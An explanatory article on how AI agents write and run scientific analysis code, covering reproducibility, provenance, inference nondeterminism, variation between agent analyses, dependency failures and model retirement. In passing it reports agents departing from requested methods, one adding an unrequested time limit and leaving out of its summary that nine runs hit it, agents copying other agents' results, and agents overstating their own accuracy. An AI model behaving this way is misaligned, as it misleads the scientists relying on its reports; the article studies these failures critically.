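# Reproducibility, traceability and unsafe code execution in AI-assisted scientific software

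## How AI agents write and run scientific code

Scientific software turns measurements and equations into results by cleaning data, fitting statistical models, running simulations and drawing figures. Scientists have long written much of it themselves, but many now ask a language model to write it, and newer systems also run the code they write. An *agent* here is a language model that works towards a task in repeated steps, writing code or calling other software, reading the output and choosing what to do next. An ordinary program called a *harness* passes context to the model, runs its code and keeps logs.

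*Charting a Course for AI in Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a 2025 survey of researchers worldwide in which 58% used AI tools in their work, up from 37% in 2024, but only 27% thought they had adequate training. Some researchers use agents for large projects. Harvard Physics's examples of research done with agents include a particle-physics calculation that Matt Schwartz ran from start to finish in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, over 270 sessions.

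Scientists who use AI agents to write and run code worry that nobody will be able to repeat a result or trace how the agent got it, and that running code no person has reviewed will destroy data or expose a system. These worries all arise in one short cycle in which the agent writes, runs and revises code.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a hydrologist asks an agent for the mean annual runoff of a river basin, with a figure showing it year by year. Runoff here means the depth of water that a year's river flow would make if it lay evenly over the basin:

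mean annual runoff = mean discharge × seconds in a year ÷ basin area upstream of the gauge

A river that carries 50 cubic metres a second out of a basin of 2,000 square kilometres delivers about 1.58 billion cubic metres a year, or a depth of 789 millimetres over the basin.

The harness puts the hydrologist's message into a longer prompt with standing instructions and a list of tools, which are functions outside the model that it can call by name. The model replies with a call to a tool that runs Python code, and supplies a script that downloads daily discharge from a public archive, averages it, applies the formula and draws the plot. The harness runs the script, which crashes because the discharge column has a different name from the one the model guessed. The harness then appends the tool call to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model, a procedure InfoQ (2026) describes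 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model corrects the name. The second run crashes on blank entries, so the model adds a line that drops every day without a reading, and the third run finishes.

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* calls this cycle the heart of every agent. The cycle repeats until the model stops calling tools and writes a message to the user. In that message, the hydrologist reads that the basin's mean annual runoff is 884 millimetres.

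The blank days were winter days, when ice stopped the gauge and the river ran low. Dropping them raised the mean discharge from 50 to 56 cubic metres per second. This is a *silent failure*, a run that finishes with a plausible but wrong result and, unlike a crash, returns no error message to the model.

In *free-form code generation*, the agent writes new analysis code for each request. This can make results hard to repeat. If a request does not specify the data archive, the years or the treatment of missing days, the model chooses them when it writes the script, and it may choose differently the next time.

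Each revision makes the result harder to trace. Of the three scripts, only the last survives unless the harness kept them all. One line that the hydrologist never asked for changed the answer by 95 millimetres. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026), a position paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that existing ways of verifying experiments do not account for systems that make thousands of decisions without a person involved. It also raises the question of who is responsible for those decisions.

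Code can do damage once the harness runs it. OpenAI points out that an agent's output includes any changes its tool calls make to the user's machine, as well as its closing message. An unrestricted script has the hydrologist's own permissions, so a line meant to clear temporary files could delete the raw data. One response is a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and computing resources the code can reach. Another is a *curated execution layer*, a fixed set of tested, versioned operations that the agent must use instead of code it has just written.

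### Reproducible, traceable, correct

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as "obtaining consistent results using the same input data; computational steps, methods, and code" and the same "conditions of analysis". This is narrower than the loose use of "reproducible" to mean trustworthy, which is common. Reproducing a result often means getting identical numbers, though some computations allow an accepted range of variation. Replicability means that separate studies of the same scientific question, each collecting its own data, get results that agree. For example, a second team that measured the same river with its own gauge would be attempting a replication.

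*Provenance* is the recorded history of a result. The World Wide Web Consortium's standard, *PROV-DM*, defines it as "information about entities, activities, and people involved in producing a piece of data". A good record provides *traceability*, the ability to follow a result back to the data, code, settings and decisions that produced it.

A result can be reproducible, traceable or correct without being either of the other two. Suppose the hydrologist archives the final script, the software versions and a discharge file that is already missing the winter days. Everyone who reruns the script gets 884 millimetres, but that number is wrong, and nobody can trace it back to the gauge because nobody kept the original download or the step that cleaned it.

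Suppose the harness logged everything except the data, for which it kept only the archive's address. A reader can find the line that dropped the winter days, but the archive has since revised its records, so a rerun gives a third number. The original figure of 884 was wrong regardless of the revision. Or suppose the agent estimated the winter flows sensibly and returned 789, and the hydrologist then copied the figure into a paper and deleted the session. That figure is right, but nobody can rerun the calculation or trace how the agent produced it.

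The National Academies note that a second researcher who reruns mistaken code gets a consistent but incorrect result, but that sharing the code at least gives others a chance to find the mistake. Sharing code alone is of limited use when agents do the research, however. *Autonomous Research Agents (2026)*, a survey of systems that carry out research, reports that 83% of them release code but only 38% release execution traces (time-ordered logs of a run) and seeds (the starting values that fix a program's random choices). Without traces and seeds, outsiders have no evidence that the released code produced the published number.

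### Research software before agents

Scientific code was often not well tested before AI agents began writing it, and comparisons with agents should take that into account. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) cites a 2014 British survey of 417 university researchers, in which 56% wrote software themselves and one in five of those had never been trained to do so. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues), a field report that OpenAI published in July 2026, describes small teams writing tools for a single grant or paper, under incentives that reward new results over maintenance. Some of those prototypes then became infrastructure for a whole field.

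Li and colleagues cite a study in which 74% of more than 9,000 published scripts in R, a statistics language, failed on their first run in a clean environment. When testers followed the documented instructions, 57.1% of 98 tools for analysing genomes and similar data failed to install. One political science journal had universities rerun the analysis in every article it received, and the National Academies report that 8 of the first 116 articles reproduced on the first attempt. Scientists also lost track of their choices of data and settings. Tools for recording these choices existed by 2019, but most scientists did not use them, according to the National Academies.

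Silent failures also predate AI agents. Buntz (2025), *Software broke scientific reproducibility. AI hallucinations made it worse*, recalls that the structural biologist Geoffrey Chang retracted five papers after finding a bug in an analysis script in 2006. Agents mainly change how much code there is and who understands it. A scientist who wrote a bad script by hand had at least made the choices in it, and could often explain them.

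### How scientists check generated code

The best evidence on what scientists do with generated code comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who analysed 527 written accounts from a 2025 survey of researchers who program. Each respondent described one recent task, how they used an AI tool for it, and how they decided the output was acceptable. The team could classify 506 of the accounts, and many mentioned more than one check.

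| Check described | Share of the 506 accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Relied on domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person to review it | 2.0% |

How much a successful run proves about the code depends on the task. If a scientist asked for thicker lines on a graph, looking at the graph is probably the right check. For cleaning or merging data, O'Brien and colleagues note, a successful run proves little because errors may not be visible in the output. Many respondents did more than run the code, and some built small datasets with obvious answers. Others checked less carefully. One admitted to reading less as the code grew more complicated and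 resorting to "running the code and seeing what happens".

Respondents also rated their confidence in their own evaluation of the output on a scale from 1 to 5. This confidence had almost no relation to how many checks they described (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). It was more strongly correlated with confidence in the AI tool (0.33) and with confidence in doing the task unaided (0.30). Respondents may have relied on trust instead of checking, or they may have done checks they did not describe. O'Brien and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their data. In either case, a scientist's confidence in the code is poor evidence of how carefully they checked it.

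These figures are lower bounds on what people did, and they come almost entirely from respondents working in the United States. Most respondents were not using agents, as 61.7% named ChatGPT as their main tool and 1.4% named Claude Code. The move to agents probably makes the most common check less useful, since an agent has usually run the code several times before the scientist sees anything. Evidence from outside the exchange between the scientist and the tool still helps, such as a hand calculation, an older program or a colleague's opinion. The hydrologist could compare 884 millimetres with a published value for the basin. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition (2026)*, a paper on particle-physics analysis, goes further, requiring that a scientist be able to confirm that the code implements the intended physics and to inspect any assumption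 the model introduced.

Scientists' stated demands of agents are stricter than the habits reported in the survey. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in November 2026, reports interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists. Many would gladly hand over large datasets, coding, documenting procedures and administrative work. But checking the final answer would not be enough, because they may also need to know whether the agent followed the requested method, what it left out and which files it opened. A technically correct result may be unusable if the agent read confidential data along the way. Ai2 groups the concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency, and proposes coding tests that would also check whether an agent accesses files without authorisation.

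These views come from seventeen people in Ai2's existing network, so we can't tell how common they are, but a separate user study had similar findings. In *From Overload to Insights (2026)*, scientists were willing to rely on an agent that cited its sources, explained what it was doing and let them intervene. The agent showed them a checklist of planned steps before it acted, so they could correct the plan.

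### Faster software, and who looks after it

The case for accepting these risks is that agents do work scientists could not otherwise get done. The OpenAI field report collects eight projects, mostly in the life sciences. In one, the team replaced 15 quality-control programs for genetic sequencing data with a single program, RustQC, and cut the processing time for a large dataset from 15 hours 34 minutes to under 15 minutes. In another, agents moved MHCflurry, a model used in immunology, off an ageing software framework, changing nearly 10,000 lines while keeping its predictions within small tolerances of the originals. An earlier attempt had failed in early 2025, and The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* reports that the developer, Sergey Feldman, blames the AI models of the time.

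OpenAI sells such agents. According to its summary of the report, five of the eight projects used only its Codex, and three combined Codex with Claude Code. The contributors wrote about projects they had already completed, so the collection cannot show how often similar attempts fail. The report nevertheless describes the agents' limits. They were most effective where the team could compare their work with an external reference, such as the old program's exact output, and their own assessments of whether they had finished were unreliable. Philip Ewels, who led RustQC, described them as "eloquent, convincing, and confidently wrong in ways that are easy to miss", and never let them judge their own accuracy.

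In seven of the eight projects, people spent much of their effort on building and interpreting tests. In HelixForge, a tool that inserts known mutations into sequencing data, a faulty check even led the agent to change code that was not causing the problem. In the eighth project, a sequencing simulator called HI.SIM, the agent built its own checks and cut the running time by about 31% while keeping the output byte-for-byte identical to the original. The agent seems to have managed this because it had an exact target to match, which new research often lacks.

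Maintenance is harder to hand over to agents. Old scientific programs have undocumented behaviour that other people's work depends on, and Li and colleagues warn that easily produced rewrites could split users and the few qualified reviewers among many similar versions. They advise talking to the existing maintainers well before release. FastQC's author declined to replace the widely used quality-control program with the team's rewrite, so the team added its improvements to the original, which then ran three times as fast. The aligner STAR no longer had an active maintainer, and its replacement went to a research consortium so that support would not depend on one person. The hydrologist's runoff script has no maintainer and no older version to compare it with, and the agent will write a new script for the next request.

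## Why the same request may not give the same result twice

If the hydrologist sends the same request again next month, the agent may report a different runoff. The model can produce different text from the same prompt, and the new text may use a different method. A saved script may also behave differently with newer versions of the packages it relies on, and the company that runs the model may have withdrawn the model. These causes need separate remedies. For example, making a program's random choices repeatable does not restore access to a withdrawn model.

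### Sampling, temperature and server load

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software around it converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(score of i ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(score of j ÷ T) over all tokens j

The software then picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, which is called *sampling*. The *temperature*, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. Suppose the model has reached the line of the script that deals with blank days, and the only plausible continuations are dropping the days, with a score of 2, and estimating them from neighbouring days, with a score of 1. At temperature 1 the model drops the days in 73% of runs and estimates them in 27%. At temperature 0.5 the split is 88% to 12%. At temperature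 zero the software always takes the token with the highest score.

Temperature zero should therefore give the same text every time. In practice it often doesn't, because of the way computers add. A computer stores a number such as 0.1 with a fixed count of significant digits, about 16 in the usual format for scientific work, and rounds after every operation. The order of the operations can then change the result:

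(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 means a 1 followed by 20 zeros. Writing out 0.1 + 1e20 exactly takes 22 digits, so the computer rounds the sum to 1e20, and the 0.1 is lost before the subtraction. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. The example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. In another of its examples, a program added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

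A model performs a huge number of such additions for every token, and their order can change from one run to the next. Thinking Machines Lab shows that parallel processing on the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model is not the main cause, since multiplying the same two matrices on the same GPU gives identical results every time. Engineers often blame parallel processing because the order in which the GPU's many cores finish could set the order of the additions.

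The same request can give different results because other people are using the server. The server handles requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is. The small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up the work differently for different batch sizes. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the row is alone in its batch, one processor computes a + b while another computes c + d, and the kernel then adds the two subtotals. If the batch holds four rows, there are enough whole rows to keep both processors busy, so a single processor adds a, b, c and d in turn. Rounding can make the two totals differ in their last digits.

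Such a difference matters only when it reverses the order of two tokens with almost equal scores. But the model bases each new token on all the earlier ones, so one changed token can change everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a server that was mixing requests together. The two outputs for a request often matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most diverged almost at once after it.

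Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by asking Qwen3-235B, a model anyone can download, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab used kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

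The first difference was harmless because both birthplaces are correct. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether server load also changes answers, using 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load. Load mostly affected the phrasing. For one Qwen model, it changed the wording on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, or 2.5%. For a larger Llama model, the figures were 484 and 16. An agent is more exposed to this variation than a model answering a single question, because it calls the model many times and each reply becomes part of the next prompt.

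### What determinism costs

Kernels that give the same result at any batch size used to be slow. In Thinking Machines Lab's own speed test, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies with its normal software, 55 seconds with the first version of these kernels and 42 seconds with an improved version. Three systems from 2026 reduced this slowdown in different ways.

LLM-42, which appeared in January, lets the server generate text the fast way and then recomputes it in blocks of a fixed size, so that the additions in the check always happen in the same order. If the two versions differ, the system discards the original text from the first differing token onwards and continues from the checked version. It checks only the requests that need repeatable output. In the existing deterministic mode of SGLang, a popular program for serving models, one such request among 11 cut the speed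 of all 11 by 56%. Gond and colleagues report a loss of about 3% with LLM-42.

CoRun, from August, keeps the fast kernels but always gives them the same batch size. It processes each prompt alone, then fills the batch with dummy entries while the model writes its replies. Zhao and colleagues measured 15% to 324% more output per second than with batch-independent kernels. The method suits a busy server. With only one active request and more than 64 places to fill, CoRun was slower than the batch-independent kernels.

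Detent followed in November. Many fast kernels already give the same result for any batch, and with those, results vary only because of which kernel the server chooses. Detent fixes that choice in advance. Servers running it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal, while the deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

Speed is therefore no longer a strong reason to accept variable output, at least for those who run their own server. Xin and colleagues guarantee matching outputs only within one deployment, with one model and fixed settings, and Zhao and colleagues make no promise across different hardware or software versions. Scientists who use a model through a company's online service depend on the company to install these systems. The guarantees also apply only to identical prompts. An agent's prompt includes the output of every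 tool it has called, so the prompt changes if the discharge archive adds even a single day of data.

Making output repeatable does not necessarily make it better. A deterministic agent could make the same mistake on every run, such as dropping the winter days. On the mathematics problems, the Qwen model scored 93.5% and 94.2% with Detent's two configurations and between 93.7% and 94.0% on the ordinary server.

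### Different methods from the same instructions

Variation in wording matters most when it leads to a different analysis. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a task that a junior analyst might be given, using 12 yearly files of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. Each model had to write code that combined the files, marked reappointments, calculated each department's yearly reappointment rate, used regression to test whether that rate depended on the number of appointments, and drew a plot. The models received the task as either one prompt or five, at four temperature settings, with ten runs of each combination, for a total of 480 runs.

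Runs with the same settings could give different results even at temperature zero. The models tended to match a human analyst's output on the regression. They matched it least often on the two steps before the regression, marking the reappointments and totalling them by department. The instructions did not specify how to order records that tied in a sort, or whether to keep records with no department name. How a run handled these records affected the regression, so the estimated slopes fell into clusters, some positive and some negative. Like the human analyst, most runs found no statistically significant relationship, but a few would have led a reader to conclude that there was one.

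Cui and Alexander do not treat every departure from the human analysis as a mistake, since several methods may be reasonable. Their test used one dataset, and the models received no output from running their code. Users cannot always lower the temperature. In the test, GPT-5-mini accepted only the default temperature, and GPT-5.2 accepted a temperature setting only with its built-in reasoning switched off.

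Agents that can run and revise their code also reach different results. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same instructions and ten years of trading records for a large American stock-market fund, about 7 billion rows. The agents had to estimate yearly trends in six properties of the market, such as trading volume and volatility. The researchers isolated the agents from one another because some agents in earlier, unisolated trial runs had found and copied others' results.

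Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. Both can be true when share prices rise. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variation between agents. The middle half of the volume estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points across all agents, but at most 0.25 points among agents that used the same measure. Specifying "dollar volume" in the request would have removed nearly all of the disagreement. On other questions, single choices explained less of the variation. For market efficiency (how fully prices reflect available information), none explained more than 17%.

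The model also affected the agents' choice of method. On market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 chose one family of measures, while all those running its Opus 4.6 chose another. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 OpenAI Codex agents, 34 of them counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. A laboratory that switches models may therefore change its method without noticing.

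The researchers also tried to bring the agents into agreement. Written reviews by other AI agents led 42% of the agents to change a measure, but the spread of results stayed almost the same. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports sharply narrowed the spread among those that ended up with the same kind of measure, mostly because they copied from the reports. When measuring volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars, with no analytical reason for either switch.

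### How a user's expectations steer the result

In these two studies, the agents had no reason to favour a particular result. Real users often hope for one, and their prompts may show it. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) tested the effect of such prompts across 4,946 runs. Agents built on four models tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets: whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI help slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold more consistent political views. Bertran and colleagues fixed in advance the quantity each agent had to estimate, and set the temperature to 1 so that the runs would vary. A separate AI auditor rejected runs with invented results or clear errors of method, and 67% passed.

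The prompts came in five versions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible and one as plausible. The other two told the agent to look for supporting evidence, and the stronger of these openly encouraged it to try many analyses until one supported the hypothesis. The agent declared the hypothesis supported more often with this strongest version than with the "implausible" version, by 34 percentage points on the television data and 66 on the programming data. Removing the runs that failed the audit narrowed the gap but did not close it. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference on its own.

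In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found that a stated belief alone could have a large effect. They compared agents with 42 teams of human researchers who had analysed the same survey data on whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Human teams in favour of immigration tended to report that support rose, while teams against it tended to report that support fell. The average gap between the two groups' estimates was 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population.

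Miao and colleagues gave each agent a short paragraph stating a belief for or against immigration and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. The gap between the two groups of agents was 0.020, or 72% of the corresponding human gap. Because the beliefs came from the prompt, this gap measures how far a prompt can steer an agent, not how much results ordinarily vary between runs. A smaller gap of 0.008 appeared even when the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real link between immigration and attitudes.

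The two studies' findings about beliefs may differ because of how much searching the agents did. Each of Miao and colleagues' agents fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. The pro-immigration and anti-immigration agents had nearly the same results in the first round, and the gap grew in later rounds. In one example, an agent from each group found that immigration was associated with slightly lower support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took this as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and moved on to a model that adjusted for them. Each step was defensible, and most of the opposing reports later passed review.

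### Human analysts disagree too

Arguably, none of this is specific to AI. Bertran and colleagues took their red-card data from an earlier study in which 29 human teams tested the same hypothesis. Twenty found a significant effect and nine did not. Gao and Xiao cite 73 teams that disagreed even about the direction of an effect in social policy, and 164 finance teams whose estimates differed by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis. By that standard, the agents' disagreement is normal, and replacing them with people would not remove it.

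The objection is right that results vary because a research question rarely settles the method. But agents change the consequences. A human team makes its choices once, usually over weeks, and others can ask about them afterwards. An agent may choose again each time someone sends the request, and each of Miao and colleagues' analyses took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. A scientist who dislikes one result can easily get another and report only the preferred one.

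Agreement between agents can also mislead. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated the trends with the same basic regression method, and none used the approach that 58% of human teams chose in the study on which the experiment was modelled. The wording of the instructions may partly explain this. Still, a scientist who ran the agent ten times would have seen ten versions of one approach and might have considered the question settled.

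Low cost also lets researchers measure how much a result depends on the method. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration data, all of which had passed an AI review, and 71% gave a negative effect. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval, the margin of uncertainty reported for a single analysis. Miao and colleagues propose that researchers also report an *m-value*, the probability that an acceptable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the published one. Of the human teams' analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05. The measure depends on which analyses the agents try, so it can leave out methods that only people would use.

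The direct way to reduce the variation is to leave the agent fewer choices. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team from the red-card study and let them depart from it where they thought that was justified. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. The hydrologist could likewise specify in the request which archive and years to use and how to treat blank days, or use an agent whose tools have these choices built in.

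### The software environment

If the hydrologist keeps the script and sends it to a colleague, it still needs other software packages to run, called its *dependencies*. Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, count these at three levels. *Claimed* dependencies are the packages the agent lists. *Working* dependencies are those plus any found to be missing when someone tries to run the code. *Runtime* dependencies are everything the program loads as it runs, including the packages that its packages need. In one machine-learning project, the agent listed three packages, the code needed a fourth, and 52 loaded at runtime.

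The study gave 100 programming tasks to each of three agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, and asked for complete code with every dependency and its version. The researchers then tried to run each of the 300 projects on a clean machine. Without repairs, 205 (68.3%) ran. The rate was 89.2% for Python, 61.9% for JavaScript and 44.0% for Java. Although the paper focuses on dependencies, a missing package caused only 10 of the 95 failures.

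| Cause of failure | Projects |
|---|---|
| Bugs in the code | 50 |
| Code too malformed to process | 16 |
| Other, including clashes between package versions | 15 |
| Missing dependency | 10 |
| Conflict with the system | 4 |

The Python figure is the most relevant to science because many researchers use Python and few use Java. But the tasks covered general software, such as web servers and business applications, as well as data analysis. The agents date from 2025, and today's are much more capable, so they probably fail less often. The count of hidden packages is less reliable than the success rates, because Vangala and colleagues say in one place that Python projects loaded 2.5 times as many packages as the agent had listed, and in another that they loaded 12.3 times as many.

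A project that runs today may also fail or change its output later. If a list names packages without versions, the package manager (the program that installs them) fetches the current releases, which may treat missing values differently or use different defaults. A *lock file* prevents this by recording the exact version of every package, including those that other packages depend on. Package managers can write one automatically. Vangala and colleagues recommend publishing it with the code, because the agent's own short list doesn't specify most of the versions.

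A lock file usually covers only the packages of one programming language. A *container* bundles the script with its packages, system libraries and settings so that another computer can run them together. Docker is the best-known tool for making containers. Scientists should keep the finished container as well as the instructions for building it, because an instruction to "install the latest version" will produce a different container next year.

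Neither of them keeps the hardware the same. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a calculation that gives identical results on one GPU may give slightly different ones on another GPU model, for the same reason that server load changes a reply. They also don't protect against revisions to the river archive's records, so the hydrologist has to keep the original file, or at least a version number and a checksum. A checksum is a short code computed from the file's contents that shows whether they have changed.

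### When the model is withdrawn

Scientists can store their software and data, but most cannot store the model. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched the abstracts of biomedical papers from 2022 to March 2026 for studies that had applied a named language model. They found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models in 5,242 papers. For 41.6% of these mentions, the company had retired the model, or planned to, no later than two years after the paper came out. For 2.9%, the company had already retired it by the day of publication.

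Commercial models made up 77.7% of the mentions, and companies retire them quickly compared with the time it takes to publish research. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that named it appeared after that. OpenAI scheduled the original GPT-5 for retirement in December 2026, 16 months after its release, and at least 170 papers already named it. Companies can also change a model without changing its name, which a count based on retirement dates misses.

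Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require authors to report the exact model version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" instead of "GPT-4o". For work that others must be able to repeat years later, they recommend models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and archive the numbers that define the model. An exact version name helps readers understand what happened, but it doesn't let them run a model that the company has withdrawn. An archived model avoids that problem, but it still needs suitable hardware and one of the deterministic servers to give the same text again.

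These papers used a model to do part of the research, such as summarising clinical notes. Retiring a model does much less harm if it only wrote the analysis code, because the code still exists.

### Rerunning the agent or rerunning its code

Someone can therefore try to repeat an agent's work in two ways. One is to send the same request to the same agent and hope that it does the same thing again. The other is to run the final code without the agent, using the software environment and exact data it left behind, and check whether the numbers match.

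Rerunning the code an agent wrote is far more attainable than repeating the agent's behaviour. Repeating the behaviour requires the same model version, harness and prompts, identical output from every tool, and a server that adds numbers in the same order. The scientist usually controls only some of these, and the model may become unavailable. Rerunning the code needs no language model. The hydrologist's script is an ordinary program that can be run again with a lock file or container, a copy of the discharge data and any random seeds. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) adopt rerunning the code as the aim for agents in the Earth sciences, and ask for machine-readable provenance that keeps published results executable.

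Because hardware can change the last digits, the test should allow a stated numerical tolerance:

|rerun result − original result| ≤ tolerance

For a runoff of 789 millimetres, a tolerance of 0.5 millimetres would allow for rounding and still catch the 95-millimetre error from the missing winter days if only one of the two runs contained it. The scientist should set the tolerance before the rerun, because one chosen afterwards could be made wide enough to accept any difference. In some simulations, such as weather models, tiny rounding differences grow until individual days no longer match, so the comparison has to use averages or other statistics.

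Gao and Xiao applied this kind of test to ten published studies in management and economics. Their agents used the original researchers' shared data and code to recompute the main estimates, which matched the published figures to within rounding. Gao and Xiao had selected studies whose materials made this possible, so the result does not show how often it would work for other studies.

If the code itself calls a language model, say to classify thousands of field notes, rerunning it raises the same problems of sampling and model retirement. Saving the model's classifications as data is the practical solution because it lets others repeat every later step, though not the classification itself.

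A successful rerun can still repeat a mistake, as it would with the hydrologist's 884 millimetres. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent plotted the water balance of large river basins. The values were within a few per cent of the reference and looked plausible, but the script did not weight each grid cell by how much of it was land.

Rerunning an analysis also doesn't test whether other reasonable methods would give the same result. After reproducing the ten published studies, Gao and Xiao's agents ran 1,755 variations on the analyses. In two of the ten, none of the variations that the agents had judged acceptable kept both the direction and the statistical significance of the published result. The final script also doesn't show what the agent tried and rejected. Each of Miao and colleagues' agents reported one model out of 100, and someone who received only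 that model's code could reproduce the estimate exactly without learning that the other 99 existed.

Running the agent again is more useful for testing how much a result depends on the method. Cui and Alexander recommend doing many independent runs, using models from at least two companies, and reporting how much the results vary. Wide variation is a sign that the request left an important choice open. Close agreement is weaker evidence that the result is reliable, because the agents may all have made the same mistake.

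## How code that runs without error can still be scientifically wrong

When a script finishes normally, the harness receives an exit code of 0, which means only that the script reached its end without an unhandled error. The interpreter, the program that runs the script, stops at broken syntax, a missing file or an undefined variable. It has no information about what the numbers stand for, so it will add millimetres to inches without raising an error.

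In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) had agents built on six models write programs for finite element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces to calculate how it bends or vibrates. One harness, SimpleAgent, accepted a program only if the agent's latest run had finished without error (exit code 0). Agents submitted 501 programs through it, and 146 (29%) failed a comparison with reference solutions.

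### Mistakes, unsuitable methods and changed experiments

An *implementation mistake* is code that does not do what the agent meant it to do. Suppose the hydrologist asks for the basin's mean annual rainfall, in order to estimate evaporation. The basin has 400 square kilometres of upland with 1,500 millimetres of rain a year, and 1,600 square kilometres of lowland with 900 millimetres. A script that forgets to weight by area gives one answer, and a correct script gives another:

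without weights: (1,500 + 900) ÷ 2 = 1,200 mm

with weights: (400 × 1,500 + 1,600 × 900) ÷ 2,000 = 1,020 mm

Over many years, evaporation is roughly rainfall minus runoff. With the correct runoff of 789 millimetres, the two scripts give evaporation of 411 and 231 millimetres. An 18% error in rainfall becomes a 78% error in evaporation, and either figure would be plausible for a cool basin.

Unit errors can also leave code that runs but is scientifically wrong. Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, asked eight models for scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. The hardest task was to simulate a niobium projectile hitting a target at 2 kilometres per second. Scripts frequently gave the speed as 2000, the value in metres per second, but the simulation used ångströms per picosecond. The correct value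 was 20, so those scripts specified an impact a hundred times too fast. Some scripts, for this and easier tasks, set the spacing of atoms in the crystal to a placeholder value of 1 ångström. Of the 80 scripts for the impact task, 13 ran and one was correct. Two of the 13 ran only after the researchers switched off the forces between atoms. The models had written each script in one go, without running it.

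Code uses an *unsuitable method* when it works as intended but cannot answer the question. Dropping the winter days from the river record is an example, since the agent meant to drop them. A subtler example comes from the impact task, which required free boundaries. LAMMPS has two valid settings for these, but one works only if the script also enlarges the simulated box to make room for fast-moving atoms.

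In a *departure from the protocol*, the agent runs a different experiment from the one requested. The blog Marginally Interesting (2026) describes an agent that added a 30-second time limit to a simulation without being asked. Nine of the 20 cases hit the limit, and the agent ignored this in its summary. The blogger suspected that an earlier warning about slow database queries, still in the agent's context, had prompted the change.

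A test with a known answer can expose an implementation mistake, but recognising an unsuitable method takes knowledge of the subject. Someone has to compare the code with the request to find a departure from the protocol.

### Debugging by feedback

The agent fixes crashes well by running and revising its code, because the interpreter reports the type of error and its line. Omitting an area weight produces no error message, so the agent stops with the mistake still in the code.

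The loop of running and fixing code can also introduce errors, because it ends after any edit that stops the crash. Suppose a program runs out of memory while training a model on 100,000 images. Loading the images in smaller groups or training on only 10,000 of them would both let the program finish with exit code 0, but only the second changes the experiment.

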